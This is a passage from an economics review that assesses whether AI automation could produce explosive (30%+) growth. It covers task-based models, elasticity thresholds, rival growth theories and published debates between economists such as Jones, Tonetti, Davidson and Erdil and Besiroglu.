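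Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless put the chance that regulation blocks explosive growth at only 10–33%. Governments could control large training runs for some time because the runs need so much hardware. But better software and cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of training, and enforcement would require more and more surveillance. The economic and military rewards would also tempt countries to abandon the restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to work somewhat like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it.

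Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but people smuggled out both, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This is good evidence that secrets leak across borders, but much weaker evidence about whether a government can restrict what happens on its own territory, where a robot factory needs land, a power connection and permission to operate.

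People and organisations also need time to adjust, because workers have to change jobs, firms have to reorganise, and customers have to trust the results. GATE models only the extremes, in which displaced workers either change jobs instantly or never do, and critics have complained that it leaves out the slow spread of new technology through the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu don't estimate this delay separately. The delay would probably shrink once machines ran whole supply chains, but it could easily lengthen the period before that.

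### The overall odds

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth. They give each of five objections a 10–33% chance of being decisive: regulation, fixed inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, difficulty in making AI do what people intend, and official statistics that fail to record the growth. They give each of the other four a 1–10% chance: unexpectedly hard research, a preference for goods and services made by humans, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and physical limits.

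If these nine risks were independent, the midpoints of the ranges would leave a 24% chance that none of them blocked explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance of explosive growth as "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33–66%, given AI that can do most or all tasks. They justify the higher figure by arguing that the risks are correlated, because how good AI is at solving problems would affect several bottlenecks at once. The argument is sound, but the correlation would have to be strong to double the probability. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even".

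Davidson similarly judged in 2021 that AI robots able to replace human workers would have a more than one-in-three chance of leading to explosive growth. Potlogea and Ho give no number of their own but reject chances below 1% or above 99%. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate covers this whole century, so it is compatible with explosive growth starting several decades after machines become able to do the work.

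## When a few jobs remain unautomated

The strongest results so far assume that machines can do every job. If people still do a few essential tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, those tasks, which economists call weak links, eventually limit how fast the whole economy can grow. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed in cold weather.

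Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links will delay most of the economic gains from AI. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. (The harms could come sooner, since damaging one link may be enough.)

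### Output as a combination of tasks

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, machines do a fraction f of all tasks and people do the rest. Each automated task gets K/f of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − f) of labour, so output is

Y = A · (f·(K/f)^ρ + (1 − f)·(L/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ below 1, ρ is negative, and the machine term shrinks to zero as K grows without limit. That leaves a ceiling on output:

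Y = A · L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's ceiling on AI research has the same form. Adding machines cannot lift output above the ceiling, but automating more tasks raises it, because the same number of people then concentrate on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.3, halving the share of tasks that people do raises the ceiling 2.7-fold.

Suppose machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth from automation alone then settles at

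g_Y = m / (1 − σ)

Aghion and colleagues simulate this case. The automated share of tasks rises from zero toward 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of income on each of them, while human work stays expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It explains how US growth could stay near 2% through 150 years of automation, and why automating nearly everything would not necessarily make growth explosive.

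Research works the same way. Automating a fixed part of it gives a one-off boost, but continuing automation has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With λ at 1,

g_A = r × (m/(1 − σ) + growth rate of the number of researchers)

When machines made all the goods and fixed inputs had a 5% share, 30% growth required the number of researchers to rise by 4.5% a year. With σ at 0.3, automating about 3.2% of the remaining research tasks each year would therefore replace that rise.

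### What unlimited machine work is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines could do certain tasks without limit and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share x of output today, the answer is

new output / old output = (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises to 1/(1 − x) times its old level. The same arithmetic applies to a product made in consecutive steps that take 100 hours in total. If machines make 50 hours' worth of those steps instantaneous, the product takes 50 hours and output doubles.

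Jones uses this version in talks. Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. But the gain roughly equals software's share of output only when σ = 0.5. The baseline in his paper with Tonetti is σ = 0.3, which gives a smaller gain.

| Share of output (x) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
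| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 72 times |

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports one of these results. If cognitive labour made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it, output would rise by only 19%. The formula gives the same figure at σ = 0.2.

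The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it assumes that the people and equipment replaced by machines do nothing else. The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and output would rise to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level, however low σ was. The 19% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the period just after a sudden change, before office workers have retrained as electricians or carers, but a poor guide to the effect over decades. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth allow people to move.

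### How automation raised productivity in the past

Those simulations rest on an analysis of US growth since 1950. A firm automates a task when machines become cheaper than people. At that moment the two methods cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task while people hardly improve.

Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth in private business, which averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, into a part that multiplies labour and a part that multiplies capital. The labour part grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and with σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 2.4% a year (1.7% / 0.7). That leaves about −0.1% a year for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do a given task.

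Practically all the growth must therefore have come from better machines. Since capital earned only 35% of income, machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The gap was at least 3.2 points in agriculture and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only used better machines for tasks already automated, productivity growth in private business would have been at least 87% lower.

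These estimates depend on a weak measure of automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By that count, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation had been half as high, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible because machines can often easily do work that people find hard.

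The evidence for a low σ is better. The estimates Jones and Tonetti cite for capital and labour run from 0.3 to 0.7, and σ between tasks should be lower still, because firms can also replace people by automating further tasks. Computers provide more direct evidence, since their share of US income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power became vastly more abundant. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen.

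### Growth in Jones and Tonetti's scenarios

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model, with an r of 1/3. New ideas raise the productivity of machines by the same percentage in every task, but machines start out much better at some tasks than at others. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate one task after another. Output grows, and part of it goes to more research, which produces more new ideas.

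One scenario continues the pattern of private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives the March 2026 version's figures for growth in income per person.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
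| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | Just over 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | Just over 2% | 9.6% |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |
| Long run, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% | Hyperbolic |
| Long run, if 3% of tasks always stay human | Falls towards 0.5% | Falls towards 0.5% |

In the slower scenario, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people affects where the economy ends up in the long run, but makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

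The faster scenario is even faster in Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay. Growth reaches 13%, by 2040 according to a later reply, which is the fastest growth by that date in any version. If growth follows the hyperbolic pattern of the 2030s, it passes 30% around 2052 in the March version and about five years earlier in the May version.

Jones and Tonetti treat the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between. Their model mostly predicts a delay in explosive growth, though it is often used to argue against such growth. Unless some tasks can never be automated, the feedback eventually makes growth explosive in the faster scenario, and even in the slower one growth rises to 19% or more.

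### How fast automation has to be

When σ is below 1, Davidson and colleagues' network model requires automation to be "fast enough," and Jones and Tonetti's model can quantify how fast that is.

With r at 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology has to raise output by more than 3% for growth to keep accelerating. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the stock of ideas grows by 1% a year. Over the same year, people improve by 0.5% and automation adds m/(1 − σ). The strength of the feedback is therefore roughly

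(0.5% + m/(1 − σ)) / 3%

and growth is hyperbolic if this exceeds 1.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year (m) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the estimate for private business) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

At σ = 0.3, the threshold for m is 1.75% a year, almost exactly the historical estimate, so small errors matter a great deal. The full model puts the feedback at 0.95 for private business, which gives long-run growth of 19% if population grows by 1% a year. At 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%, and above 1 there would be no steady rate. An estimate based on ChatGPT's reading of economic history can't show whether the economy is above or below the threshold.

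Passing the threshold doesn't bring explosive growth soon, as the 2050s date in the computer scenario shows. For automation alone to produce 30% growth at σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over roughly 18% of the remaining human tasks every year, about eleven times the historical pace. Investment also has to keep up with automation. Aghion and colleagues note that if automation runs too far ahead of investment, capital's share of income goes to 100% and the economy behaves like Y = AK, where 30% growth still requires an A of about 1.4.

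Whether automation could go that fast depends on how many very hard tasks there are. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises with technological progress. If there is a hardest task, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will be able to do it by a definite date. If there isn't, some tasks always remain, and the pace of automation depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as they get harder.

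In the business-as-usual scenario, steady progress in computing automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth stays close to that of the past century. Two other scenarios assume that machines can do every task within 20 years in one case and five in the other, a range taken from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growth in these scenarios is up to about ten times as fast, most clearly in the five-year one.

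Korinek and Suh also note that the computing used in leading AI systems has doubled roughly every six months, compared with every two years under Moore's Law, the long-running trend in chip performance. If the 1.7% rate reflects progress at the pace of Moore's Law, and automation now speeds up in proportion, machines would take over 6.8% of the remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, automation would then add about 10% a year to output. That is far above the threshold for acceleration, but only about a third of what explosive growth requires.

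### Objections to the slow scenarios

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, research improves machines equally in every task, whereas real companies have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks, where wages are highest. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and r stays the same even if AI makes researchers better at choosing what to try. Coey suggests adding digital workers as an input that companies can multiply through investment.

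The point about bottlenecks seems strongest. Companies also had an incentive to automate bottlenecks in the past, so the historical rate of automation already reflects some of it, but the incentive grows as fewer human tasks remain and each one becomes more expensive. Digital workers would change less than Coey suggests, because capital can already replace labour completely in any task where it is productive enough. They would speed up growth only if they were good at the tasks that other machines do badly.

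The blogger Bayesian Investor focuses more directly on the two crucial numbers, giving them as a σ of 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2% a year, and attributes the slow growth almost entirely to σ. Based on the table above, the automation rate appears to matter at least as much. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the feedback from 0.88 to 1.3, while automating at the computer industry's pace increases it to 1.8.

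Bayesian Investor's forecast also depends on the automation rate. The forecast is for growth of at least 30% by 2040, because Bayesian Investor expects robots able to do general work around 2030, after which σ between human tasks and machine tasks would no longer matter. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about specific jobs. They expect people to keep comforting confused patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to overtake people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

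The evidence for that date is mostly the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks AI can complete, which is assumed to extend to physical work. That rise is good evidence that the historical rate of automation, estimated from data ending in 2023 at the latest, is out of date for office work, but it is much weaker evidence about physical jobs such as wiring a house. If automation of physical work continued at the old pace, that work would become the weak link that limits output.

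### A burst from partial automation

Explosive growth may not require automating the last few tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid partial automation could cause a burst of explosive growth, which would fade as the remaining human tasks began to limit output. How long the burst could last depends on how much automation raises the maximum possible output.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. The table shows what happens if that share falls and then levels off, assuming σ is 0.3 and technology does not otherwise improve.

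| Tasks that stay human for good | Rise in the ceiling on output | Years of 30% growth this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 times | 3.5 |
| 5% | 6.7 times | 7 |
| 3% | 14 times | 10 |
| 1% | 67 times | 16 |

How fast people's share falls matters as much as where it ends up. If it fell from 19% to 3% over 40 years instead of ten, growth would average about 7% a year and never become explosive. That would still be faster than any rich economy has sustained, and the economy would end in the same place.

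Korinek and Suh simulate a case in which AI quickly automates many jobs, perhaps most cognitive ones, but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. At first there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do. Labour is then no longer scarce and wages collapse, even though people still do some essential work. Output grows in proportion to capital, as in Y = AK. Once companies have built enough machines, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again, and wages recover and rise with output.

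The limits on building machines described earlier therefore apply to the burst. If machines are expensive or slow to build, output approaches the new ceiling gradually, and the total gain can be large without growth reaching 30% in any year.

### Jobs that people choose to keep

People may keep doing some jobs that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Societies might reserve them for humans by law, or customers might prefer a person. If enough of these jobs remain, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising even after full automation becomes technically possible. Deliberately slowing automation could also benefit workers, but the economy would forgo a growing fraction of its potential output.

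These jobs limit growth differently from electrical wiring, which a factory needs before it can produce anything. Factories don't need human priests, so machines could keep building machines at full speed. The human jobs would mainly affect what consumers receive and what national statistics record.

Statisticians usually measure real growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose human services start at 5% of spending and don't grow, while everything else grows by 30% a year. Measured growth is initially 28.5%. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between human services and other goods, is below 1, people spend a growing share of their income on human services as these become scarcer relative to everything else.

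| Years after growth begins | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 28.5% | 27% | 17% |
| 20 | 28.5% | 25% | 3% |

With σ at 0.5, human services take up 42% of spending after ten years and 91% after 20. By year 20, measured growth has fallen back to about today's rate, although the output of machine-made goods is 190 times its starting level. The low growth figure is accurate, because people who spend nine tenths of their income on human company and care gain little from another doubling of goods.

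A larger starting share would lower measured growth immediately. If human services were 30% of spending, everything else would have to grow by 43% a year to bring measured growth to 30%. A preference for human work could therefore keep official growth below 30% even when machines can do everything else, but only if human services already make up a large share of spending or their share rises quickly as people become richer.

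## Growth theories that give a different answer

The results for automated research depend on the semi-endogenous model, in which steady growth requires ever more researchers. If a shortage of researchers is the main limit on progress, machines that do research remove that limit. In rival theories, a constant population can keep technology growing at a constant rate. These theories therefore need an explanation for why growth didn't speed up as the research workforce multiplied, and the explanations proposed are also reasons why billions of machine researchers might achieve less than expected.

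### A ceiling on the speed of research

The simplest explanation is that progress has a maximum speed, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The research equation becomes

g_A = h(R)

where h rises with research input R but never exceeds a ceiling. As Trammell and Korinek point out, this amounts to setting both β and λ to roughly zero. Ideas don't get harder to find, but extra researchers add almost nothing. The US data cannot exclude this, because they pin down only the ratio of λ to β.

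US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s without any rise in productivity growth. If a ceiling on productivity growth explains this, growth must have been close to that ceiling for decades, so the ceiling is about 1.4% a year, the average since 1948. Automating research alone would then hardly affect growth.

Automating goods production would still raise growth a great deal. With no fixed input, output is A · K, and A keeps growing at a constant rate even if the number of human researchers never rises. Growth is therefore double-exponential, which is faster than in the semi-endogenous model with a constant number of researchers, where growth was still below 10% after 150 years. Automating research as well adds nothing once progress has reached the ceiling, so growth never becomes hyperbolic.

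The table uses the same starting figures as before: output at one third of the capital stock, 25% saving and 5% depreciation.

| Ceiling on g_A | Years to 30% growth, no fixed input | Long-run growth, 5% fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 100 | 28% |
| 2% | 70 | 40% |
| 3% | 46 | 60% |

An economy with a 5% fixed share would end up just short of explosive growth at the ceiling suggested by the US record. Growth would be faster if the ceiling were higher for machine researchers or rose with technology, as in Trammell's version.

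### New products that absorb the extra research

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, proposed that extra researchers work on additional products instead of improving existing ones faster. He took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who noticed in the 1930s that inventors often solve one problem in many ways. In a single book from 1901, Gilfillan found 20 alternatives to James Watt's guide for a piston rod. A larger market can support more alternatives. Consumers gain from the variety, but each alternative needs its own researchers.

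In Young's model, a firm that wants to sell a product q times as good as the best existing version must spend an amount of labour proportional to e^(μq), where μ is a constant. If μ is 10, a 20% improvement costs 2.7 times as much as a 10% improvement, and doubling the quality costs about 8,100 times as much. The firm chooses the q at which another 1% of quality would raise its costs and its sales by the same percentage:

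μq = σ − 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between products. If σ is 12, firms improve their products by 10% in each period. Population doesn't appear in the equation. When the population doubles, the number of products doubles, and each one improves as fast as before.

Davidson gives a more general equation for this family of models. With Q for the average quality of products and N for their number, it is

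g_Q is proportional to (R/N) · Q^(−β)

with β set to zero. Growth stays constant if N rises as fast as R. In Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), output would reach infinity at a finite date if the number of firms were fixed. Profits attract new firms, however, and these spread the research more thinly.

Davidson noticed the awkward implication that a law against new products would make growth in Peretto's model hyperbolic. Trammell followed this up in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* and found the odder result that, in almost all these models, a country could produce infinite output in as little time as it liked by rapidly shrinking its range of products.

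Suppose quality improves by 1.5% a year, and cutting the number of products to a hundredth would reduce output by two thirds. Each remaining product would have 100 times as many researchers, so quality would improve at a rate of 150% a year. The economy would make up the loss within nine months and then keep pulling ahead. If this worked, any government or large company could have done it long ago.

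Trammell's *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing product variety to early modern levels would benefit people about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. Trammell concludes from the size of this missed opportunity that rising product variety is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

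Young's model avoids the problem because its research costs rise so steeply that concentrating researchers on a few products gains little. But the 2026 paper calls such steep costs empirically questionable, and assuming them comes close to assuming the result the model is supposed to explain.

Trammell therefore sees two possibilities for automation. If research costs do rise so steeply, even full automation gives double-exponential growth at best. If they don't, people have wasted most of their research on needless variety, and machine researchers that coordinated to focus on a few products could produce extremely fast growth. This could happen even if people still made all the goods and the machines were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. He considers the second possibility much less plausible.

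The first conclusion leaves out the benefit of variety. In Young's equations, a wider range of components makes final goods cheaper to produce. If an automated economy builds its machines from those goods, and the range of components grows in proportion to the number of machines, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2.13 when σ is 12. Growth would then be hyperbolic if no input were fixed.

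### Innovation that destroys its own rewards

A third group of models limits research through the profits that pay for it. An innovator earns monopoly profits only until somebody else develops something better, so faster innovation makes each success less valuable. Firms keep entering until the expected profit just covers the cost, which happens when

yearly chance of replacement = yearly profit / cost of innovating − interest rate

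If an innovation's yearly profit is 20% of its cost and the interest rate is 5%, its chance of being replaced is 15% a year, and its monopoly lasts almost seven years on average. If innovations arrived fast enough to raise that chance to 35%, each would be worth only half its cost, and firms would cut back their research.

Many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research, as Trammell and Korinek note, and still predict steady growth, so automating research changes nothing in them. Partial automation can even slow growth. In an example by Aghion, Jones and Jones, innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other stage, so firms invest less in that stage, and the loss outweighs the gain.

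Such a limit is easier to overcome than a ceiling on discovery. If automation halved the cost of innovating relative to profits, the chance of replacement in the example above would rise from 15% to 35%, so technology would advance faster. Governments could also pay for research that firms no longer found profitable.

The next table compares the theories for an economy with a constant population and no fixed inputs.

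| Theory | Machines make the goods | Machines do the research | Machines do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, r = 1/3 | Growth keeps rising, but slowly | Temporary surge | Hyperbolic |
| Ceiling on research speed | Double-exponential | Steady growth at the ceiling | Double-exponential |
| New products absorb research | Double-exponential | Steady growth, unless researchers concentrate on fewer products | Double-exponential, or hyperbolic if variety helps to build machines |
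| Innovation destroys profits | Double-exponential if innovation stays profitable | Faster, slower or unchanged | Double-exponential if innovation stays profitable |

The theories disagree mostly about research. All of them predict accelerating growth if machines make the goods, although in the last one rising interest rates could make innovation unprofitable. Even then, machines would keep building machines, and output would grow exponentially.

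### Growth from data, without researchers

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model that produces hyperbolic growth without a research sector. People and machines generate data as they perform each task, and AI systems learn from that data. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data accumulated on that task and η is below 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the last. (This η is unrelated to the one in the theory of saving.) Firms use a machine for a task once it is cheaper than a person.

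If the number of machines is fixed, automation eventually becomes very slow. When η is 0.2, as in one of the paper's illustrations, the share of tasks that people do halves only after the elapsed time rises 16-fold. If people invest in more machines, output reaches infinity at a finite date, even when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is well below 1.

A simple case shows why. Suppose machines already do everything, people save a constant fraction of output, and nothing wears out. Data and capital then both grow in proportion to all past output, so K is proportional to D, and

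Y = D^η · K, which is proportional to D^(1+η)

With η at 0.2, doubling the data multiplies output by 2.3, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Neither loop could shorten the doubling time alone, because data has diminishing returns and capital by itself gives only exponential growth.

Farboodi and colleagues leave out land and other fixed inputs. If fixed inputs had a 5% share, η would have to exceed about 0.05, which is close to the threshold for r when machines do everything. Their assumption that data never stops being useful is more doubtful. A factory that has made a billion identical bolts may have nothing left to learn from the next billion. If productivity levelled off for this reason, growth would settle at a constant rate.

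### The fine-tuning argument

Davidson puts about 75% on the semi-endogenous model, mainly because its rivals produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. With constant research effort, growth is steady only if β is exactly zero, and otherwise it fades or becomes hyperbolic. The economist Robert Solow said of an older model with this weakness that only a believer in the tooth fairy would count on such a lucky value. Models with expanding variety also require the number of products to keep pace exactly with research.

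In the semi-endogenous model, steady growth requires population to grow exponentially, which it roughly did in the twentieth century. Young objected that the model removes long-run growth, since growth fades once the market stops expanding. Davidson accepts that implication, so he expects growth to slow this century without major progress in AI. He still gives about a 25% chance that income per person in the leading economies will grow by around 2% a year until 2100, partly because economists may have missed the mechanism that keeps growth steady.

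The fine-tuning argument is weaker over a century than over the very long run. If technology initially grows by 1.5% a year and research effort stays constant, its growth rate after 150 years would be 1.2% with β = 0.1 and 1.9% with β = −0.1. Either path would be hard to distinguish from steady growth in economic data. A rival theory can therefore be close enough to the truth to matter for a forecast to 2100 without the coincidence of β being exactly zero.

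Peretto proposes that market forces might also hold a parameter in place. Davidson suspects that Peretto's model hides fine-tuning in the fixed cost of running a firm, which has to rise exactly in proportion to the firm's technology. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with technology to the power 0.9. The model also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the dominance of a few companies in search engines, chip production and meat packing.

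Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the matter by showing that research productivity has fallen even for single products such as corn. But Trammell notes that this finding also fits the rival theory if companies replace products that become too hard to improve with ones that have more room for improvement. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) presents a model in which better products keep raising consumption per person even after population stops growing.

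Trammell guesses that most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity is due to ideas getting harder to find. He worries that people who forecast the effects of AI rely too much on the semi-endogenous model, partly because its main proponent, Charles Jones, happens to be interested in AI. But rival theories may have less support than the number of economists working on them suggests, since those who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have moved on to other questions.

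### Benjamin Jones's review

Some objections to explosive growth apply whichever theory of research is right. Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and called 30% growth "very unlikely", but did not give a probability.

Davidson argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so could do it again. Benjamin Jones's first objection is that this ratio depends on very uncertain ancient figures, and that history reliably shows only a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson concedes the uncertainty but points out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth as absurd, but it is not evidence that growth will reach 30%.

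The reviewer's second argument is about the size of the change. Income per person in the United States is about 100 times what people need to survive, and 25 years of 30% growth would multiply it by roughly another thousand. Davidson replies that giving everyone the consumption of people who spend $1 million a year would raise the world average a hundredfold, enough for 18 years of 30% growth, and would not need much new infrastructure. The claim about infrastructure is hard to believe, since a hundredfold increase in large houses and private travel would require a great deal of construction. Benjamin Jones objects that this growth would mostly be poor countries catching up, which bad government often prevents.

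He also doubts that more machines would produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster. Faster travel requires a better form of transport, which somebody has to invent and test. Similarly, an AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for one to be built. This argument supports a limit on research speed, but it has less force against growth that comes from making more of existing products, although some of those, like cars, also bring little benefit when added in large numbers.

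The sharpest disagreement is over how much income would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Benjamin Jones calculates that it would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculates that it would quadruple. The formula in Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links gives both answers, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Davidson uses a σ of 2/3, and a 50% rise corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both values, but the elasticity between tasks is probably lower than that between capital and labour, which favours the smaller gain. If the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, income would triple at the lower σ and grow eightfold at the higher one. With growth of 30% a year, those increases would take about four and eight years respectively.

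Benjamin Jones and Davidson end up closer in their views than they began. Jones finds a decade or so of 30% annual growth more plausible than a century of it. A century at that rate would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agrees that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.
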